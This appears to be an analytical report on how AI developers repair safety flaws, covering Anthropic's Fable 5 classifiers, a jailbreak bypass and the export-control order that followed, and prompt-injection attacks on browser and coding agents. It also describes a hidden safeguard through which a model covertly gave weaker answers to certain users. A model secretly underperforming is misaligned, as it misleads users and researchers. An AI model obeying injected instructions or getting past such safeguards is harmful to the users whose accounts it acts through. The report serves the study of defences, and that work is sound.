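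Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing and weakening safeguards to prioritise revenue (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). Iowa alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied in a statement that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Some of the evidence may predate ChatGPT for Teens, but the states argue that adding safeguards doesn't prove the product is now safe enough.

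The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, make a similar argument about the earlier safeguards. He died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's, so even a perfect detector would not alert parents who had never linked accounts.

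## Claude Fable 5: a new filter around an unchanged model

OpenAI did much of its work on distress by retraining the model. When Anthropic had to repair Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it changed the classifiers around the model and kept the same weights. It finished the most urgent repair in under three weeks, but that repair also blocked more of customers' ordinary work.

In April, Anthropic decided that its Mythos models were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave them only to organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. On 9 June it released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. The two have the same weights, so anyone who got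 completely past Fable's safeguards would be using Mythos.

### Broad filters at launch

Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier detected such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and said at launch that it occurred in under 5% of sessions.

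A fallback to Opus 4.8 disrupts people less than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can answer most harmless questions well. It also gives a malicious user only what they could already get by choosing Opus 4.8.

The biology filter was especially broad and caught most biology questions. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had never trained it for the task. Someone could use the same ability to design a dangerous virus.

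Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they were stricter than ideal. Users soon agreed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though Fable answered it normally within days. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable wouldn't even read a blog post connected with cybersecurity. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, thought the filter was reacting to keywords.

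### The safety margin

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. A developer receives 100,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and has to choose the score above which to block a request.

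| Block requests that score above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 400 |
| 50 | 1 | 3,000 |

The lower threshold stops 5 more harmful requests and blocks 2,600 more harmless ones, or 520 harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. It is worth using if a harmful request does more than 520 times as much damage as a needless refusal. An attack on a hospital's computers could plausibly do that much damage, but a rude joke probably wouldn't. If a fallback is only a fifth as annoying as a refusal, the ratio drops to 104, so a developer with a good fallback model can justify a wider margin.

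The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a trick makes any request look 20 points safer. A dangerous request that scored 90 now scores 70, which gets past a threshold of 80 but not one of 50. A probably harmless request that scored 60 now scores 40, which gets past even the lower threshold. So a developer with a wide margin should expect people to find bypasses that unlock nothing very dangerous. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks and distinguishes them from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

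In July Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
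| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

A "dual use" task is one that both attackers and defenders perform. A hired penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, which is the problem Hugging Face's investigators ran into. More training won't completely solve this, so the fix must also include an access rule that identifies the tester.

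### From hidden to visible safeguards

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave deliberately weaker answers to users who seemed to be developing an advanced language model, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

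AI researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the practice "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity requests did.

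Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and so launch quickly with very few false positives. It warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard became visible.

That is a real trade-off, but when a safeguard is hidden, a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard interfered, and so can't report the mistake. Anthropic would have had to find nearly all the false positives itself. Researchers measuring Fable's abilities would also have got misleading results.

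### The export-control order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 during its first days and found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

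It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) repeats a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

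Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advised companies to look for software that called Fable indirectly, such as through a sales platform or coding tool, because that software might also stop working.

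The withdrawal stopped the bypass, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find and fix flaws in important software. The Amazon report was about Fable's classifiers, which Mythos 5 didn't depend on because Anthropic had already chosen who could use it.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a group of approved American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

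### The retrained classifier

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Even a small failure rate can matter if someone keeps trying. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors usage, so it may notice someone who tries the same thing a hundred times. A more important limitation is that the figure covers one known technique, so it is poor evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

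Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In July, some users decided that the returned model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), from a software blog, recounts that an outside testing firm found the cause in a day. Fable's weights were the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For customers with those tasks, the filter had much the same effect as a worse model.

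### How dangerous was the bypass?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

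Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The government has never published a technical case for the order, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that no other model was a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before such models came out. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated".

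In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged there had been no review by other departments and said none was required. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they did agree, CAISI's view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI reached it only after the order.

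The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous, because an attacker could have got them elsewhere. An official might care more about what else the technique could get the model to do. Easy vulnerabilities are a poor test of that, since weaker models can find them too. A better test would use tasks that only a Mythos model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't published the tests behind this claim in as much detail as its comparison with weaker models.

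Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for the next version compares Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model that came out later in the summer. In a test on widely used open-source software, Mythos 5 found at least a crash in 80.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But when asked to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. Mythos 5's advantage was much larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. This fits Anthropic's claim that most of what Amazon obtained was routine, and it makes the single exploit demonstration the most worrying part of the report. Even that was probably minor, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

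The government also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to the bypass. The administration had fought with the company over the Pentagon's use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials were alarmed when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

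### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic could now address the false positives it had accepted at launch. On 7 August it replaced the biology classifier after several weeks of work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the process. Staff first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted subjects from restricted ones, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then wrote new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

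In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now use Fable to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for a biology course. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

Those professional questions are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers access for such work. It took a similar approach to cybersecurity on 21 August, when it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its code-scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more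 defenders*, 2026).

The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful requests get through, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A developer can cut fallbacks by any amount by raising the threshold, so an outsider needs both numbers to tell whether a filter has become more accurate or only more permissive. The rewritten rules and new training data suggest that this filter became more accurate, but they don't show by how much.

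### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It was a new model with new weights, so this release changed more than the filter. MacRumors (2026) reported that people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the launch as a possible new playbook, in which a developer has to address customers' complaints as well as offer a more intelligent model.

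The filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal signals as it runs, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, which are a minority of the traffic. The filter blocks or allows each one based on both results.

Anthropic also changed the filter's rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Some requests therefore no longer set off the filter because the rules now permit them, not because the filter is better at recognising harmless requests. But the filter also seems to have improved, since it blocks significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's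 did.

Fable 5.1 is still more likely to fall back than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for a model that is better at cyberattacks. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, even though the two have identical weights. Fable scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

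Narrowing the filter apparently did not weaken its resistance to attack. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in an Anthropic test that gives an AI attacker 400 calls to the model and lets it go back and try again whenever the filter blocks it. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent roughly 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. However, a filter on one model can't control how people use that model's harmless answers elsewhere.

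### Releasing first or waiting

Anthropic blocked broadly, released the model, and then narrowed the filters. It says the alternative was to hold Fable back until the safeguards were much better, which would have delayed it by "weeks or months". The biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch. Fable was offline for 19 of those days, so users had about 40 days with it that they would have missed if Anthropic had waited for the classifier.

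A delay would have been little better for the people the filters blocked. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 in June would also have been using Opus 4.8 if Fable hadn't come out. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback. As long as the weaker model is a reasonable substitute, releasing early with a broad filter gives some users a better model and leaves most of the others roughly where they were.

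Releasing early also gives the developer better information, because real users ask questions that no test team would think of. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, but some business customers don't want Anthropic to store their data.

The argument for waiting is that even a broad filter may have a flaw that testers missed, and attackers can search for it all day once the model is public. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief testing period. Anthropic released the model anyway because it expected any remaining jailbreak to be slow and costly enough to detect before many people used it. That reasoning is sound for most cyberattacks, which defenders can often contain, but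 weaker for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic. Anthropic was therefore right to make the biology filter the broadest.

Releasing first also puts the developer under pressure from blocked users, who complain immediately, whereas a criminal who gets a useful answer doesn't report it. Complaints will therefore push the developer to let more requests through, and it will learn about the harmful requests its filter misses only if it deliberately tests for them.

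### Outside pressure or safety significance

Anthropic seems to have set its launch priorities by safety significance. In the month before release, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also used a broader filter, accepting that this would draw more complaints than a narrower one.

Outside pressure then determined what Anthropic fixed first. The hidden safeguard affected about 3 requests in 10,000, and Anthropic agreed to change it within two days because of a public outcry. The biology filter affected many more people and took two months to fix. Part of the reason is that sending flagged requests to an existing fallback is easier than rewriting the rules for a whole science.

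Judging by Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would rank at or near the bottom of the CJS scale the company later drafted, yet Anthropic treated it as urgent and trained a new classifier for it. The decision made sense because the flaw was keeping Anthropic's best model off the market. Under Smith's rule, the weekly cost of leaving the bypass open had risen from almost nothing to the whole value of Fable 5, and the repair took less than three weeks.

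Most of that cost came from the order, though, and very little from the bypass. A developer that combines the two in one score will lose track of how much safety a fix adds. Here the new filter may have added very little, and it interrupted programmers more often. In September Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which probably covers much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

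The strongest defence of the government's intervention is that it changed Anthropic's conduct beyond this bypass. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Those measures could help a great deal when somebody finds a serious jailbreak. The government could have asked for them without taking the model away from everyone, although Anthropic might not have agreed so quickly.

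## Prompt injection in AI agents: a flaw with no complete fix

Anthropic built Fable 5's filters to stop users from misusing the model. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, because the agent follows somebody else's hidden instructions while using the user's accounts. Developers have made this much rarer, and in some tests it no longer happened, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say the risk remains. They therefore have to decide how much more work to put into this flaw while other flaws go unfixed.

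### Instructions and data in one stream

An older flaw, SQL injection, looks similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and so read or change other people's records. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

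Language models do not separate instructions from data, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Suppose a recruiter's software instructs a model to score a CV, and the CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate. The model receives both as one run of text. A developer can mark which part is the CV, or train the model to give it less authority, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the instruction in the CV. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection.

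Making models more capable doesn't solve the problem by itself. Google DeepMind has run the same kinds of attack on successive versions of its Gemini model since early 2024. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

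### Permissions, then classifiers, then training

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing a Claude agent in the Chrome browser with 1,000 paying users. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes permissions as the first line of defence. Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic also barred Claude from financial sites and a few other categories of site, and rewrote its system prompt. The company was still building and testing classifiers to detect injected instructions.

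This order fits Smith's rule because permission checks are quick to add. A classifier needs examples of attacks to learn from, and the trial was partly a way to collect them.

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that October. Fortune (2025) reported that the browser had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode, which keeps users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. In December OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model retrained against simulated attacks and strengthened the safeguards around the model.

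OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for new attacks. It trained a language model to attack the agent and let the model practise in a simulator, where it could read the agent's private reasoning. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do. In one demonstration of an attack, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the cases it currently fails and looks for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

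OpenAI describes this as a continuous loop and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its account gives no success rates from before or after the December update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

### What training achieved for Gemini

Google DeepMind did publish figures for this kind of training. In its test, a simulated user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains an attacker's instructions. The earlier conversation includes a secret, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses one of its tools to pass the secret to the attacker. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated attackers succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every setting.

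For Gemini 2.5, Google collected thousands of successful attacks and trained the model on responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. The team first replayed a set of attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on the old model and worked 18% of the time on the new one. Then it let the attackers adapt to the new model:

| | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
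|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Second attacker | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Third attacker | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average percentage-point drop across the six comparisons. But a real attacker would choose the method that works best, and on the calendar task the best method still worked 94.6% of the time. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why the first attacker did so much better on the calendar task.

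A much simpler defence, a warning in the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information after reading untrusted material, did more on that task. With Gemini 2.0, it cut the first attacker's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for the retrained Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%, so a sentence or two in the prompt achieved most of the reduction and training added a little more. However, the warning could also stop an agent from giving a passport number to an airline when the user wants it to, and the team suspects that it would work less well against attacks with several steps. The training caused no noticeable loss in Gemini's general abilities.

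### Are Anthropic's figures comparable?

Anthropic has published four sets of results for its browser agent:

| Date | Test | Model | Basic or no safeguards | Newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Trial version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Up to 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
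| September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Each row gives a reasonable before-and-after comparison, but figures from different rows are not comparable. In the July test, for example, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time, more often than attacks on the trial version a year earlier, probably because the attacks had improved rather than because Claude had become worse. Opus 5's score fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in September with the same weights, because Anthropic had changed the test.

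The November results are the most useful for deciding what to work on, because Anthropic ran the same attacker against old and new models with old and new safeguards. Without safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the improved safeguards did more, cutting the rate to 2.0%. The original safeguards had only cut Sonnet 4's rate to 10.7%. Willison had called the trial's 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to let such an agent act alone.

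The safeguards in the 2026 tests are called auto mode. One part checks incoming material for injected instructions, and another checks each action before the agent takes it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that July's result of zero might mean the problem was over.

That seems too optimistic. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 430, even if every attempt was independent, and an attacker can send one email to thousands of inboxes. Anthropic also developed the September test's attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and replayed them on the newer ones, and replayed attacks had made Gemini 2.5 look far safer than it was in Google's testing.

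Anthropic's tests of coding agents show how much the success rate of prompt injection depends on the attacker. In July, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards. In September, a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. Checking incoming material reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically generous to the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The test also left out auto mode's check on actions. The 90.93% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to an ordinary user, but attacks can clearly succeed more often than the 0.56% reported in July.

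Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, one strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts did so in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would almost always succeed. The observed 63% suggests that some situations resist nearly every attack while others fail easily, so a developer should find the weak situations before trying to improve the average. Weakness may depend on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a screen.

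Comparing developers requires running the same attacks on all of them, which Gray Swan does with a benchmark it built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. In the September edition, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 9.2%. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The July edition put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, barely better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Neither OpenAI figure measures Atlas, which has its own safeguards.

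### A filter that weakened another defence

The September tests also showed that the cybersecurity filter on the Fable models, a retrofit against misuse, had the side effect of making users more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the original coding test, the filter classified most of the tasks as cybersecurity and sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

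The browser test had the same problem. Of the 29 successful attacks on the unprotected agent, 21 came after a fallback to an older model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, fallbacks made no measurable difference. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A regression like this appears only when the model and the filter run together, so a developer that only tests them separately would miss it.

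### Limiting the consequences first

David C argues that developers should focus on limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. They should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to use its tools, and design the system so that the worst outcome is tolerable. He recommends fixed safeguards that don't rely on a language model's judgement. One rule, which he credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent summarising a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's files.

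Suppose agents read 10,000 malicious messages a week, obey 20% of them, and cause 100 units of harm each time. A filter could reduce that share to 1%. Alternatively, the developer could remove the agents' ability to make payments, which would reduce the harm from each successful attack to 5 units.

| Defence | Weekly harm now | Weekly harm if attackers defeat the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 200,000 |
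| Filter only | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| No payments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 500 | 10,000 |

The payment limit is worth more than the filter because it doesn't depend on predicting the next attack, although the two defences look equally good in the first column. The limit is also usually quicker to build, so a developer has little reason to build the filter first.

### The loss of usefulness

Limiting what an agent can do may leave it too limited to be worth having. A customer-service agent has to read messages from strangers and act on them, and someone who wants help paying bills needs an agent that can make payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability.

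Users may also switch off restrictions that annoy them, leaving them less protected than they would be with looser restrictions they kept on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in its programming tool started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Asking for confirmation lets an agent keep its abilities while a person makes the risky decisions, but people get used to clicking "approve". Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only 6 that a person caught, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from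 937 to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run for longer without stopping. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that routine confirmations are a weak defence. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Developers should probably save confirmations for a few actions with serious consequences.

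Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its apps. This replaced a person's judgement with a classifier's, which can also fail. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with attacks designed to defeat it. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

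Anthropic has also loosened some of its original limits. The Chrome agent now asks permission to open financial sites, which it could not visit during the trial. But Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts or handle medical information, and warns that the risk is "not zero". It seems sensible to begin with strict limits and relax them as resistance to prompt injection improves, starting with actions that users can easily undo, such as labelling an email, before those they may not be able to undo, such as a bank transfer to a thief.

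### Ranking work that never finishes

Smith's rule assumes that a repair ends a flaw's harm, so a developer can't put "fix prompt injection" on its list as a single job. It can list each defence separately and rank it by the harm it would remove per week of work. Suppose prompt injection causes 40 units of harm a week, and each defence removes a share of whatever harm remains:

| Defence | Weeks of work | Share of remaining harm removed | Ratio if done first | Ratio if done in this order |
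|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Classifier | 4 | 80% | 8 | 4 |
| Retraining | 8 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.25 |

After the first two defences, only 4 units of harm a week remain, so fixing a different flaw with a ratio of 1 should come before retraining. If attackers then learn to defeat the classifier, the harm returns to 20 units a week, the ratio for retraining rises to 1.25, and retraining moves ahead of the other fix again. The developer will notice this only if it keeps testing with new attacks.

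The ratio also depends on timing. If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, adding examples of prompt injection might take only one extra week. The ratio would then rise from 0.25 to 2, and the work would be worth doing straight away.

Prompt injection can do as much total harm as before even when a smaller share of attacks succeed, because the agent may have more users. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, the success rate fell nearly eightfold, from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the new ones. If eight times as many people use the agent and attackers target each of them as often as before, the number of successful attacks stays about the same. The Chrome agent began with 1,000 users and is now open to everyone on a paid plan. Developers should therefore rank the flaw by estimated total harm, and update the estimate whenever they give the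 agent more users or more powerful tools. If the remaining risk is too high for a task, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

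## Driver-assistance and driverless cars: software recalls and hardware limits

AI developers mostly choose what to publish about a flaw and its repair, but car companies in the United States must report any safety defect they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA publishes the report and can later investigate whether the repair worked. It has opened such investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance software and Waymo's driverless cars because crashes or traffic violations continued after each company sent out its fix.

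### What a recall requires

A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle or part has a safety defect, along with a remedy that the manufacturer must provide free. The remedy can be a wireless software update, so owners don't always have to take the car anywhere.

A company recalling vehicles must tell NHTSA how many are affected, what the defect is, what danger it creates, how the company found it and what the remedy changes, as Waymo did for its school-bus defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A separate regulation, Part 577, covers notices to owners, but Waymo had nobody to notify because it owns all the affected cars.

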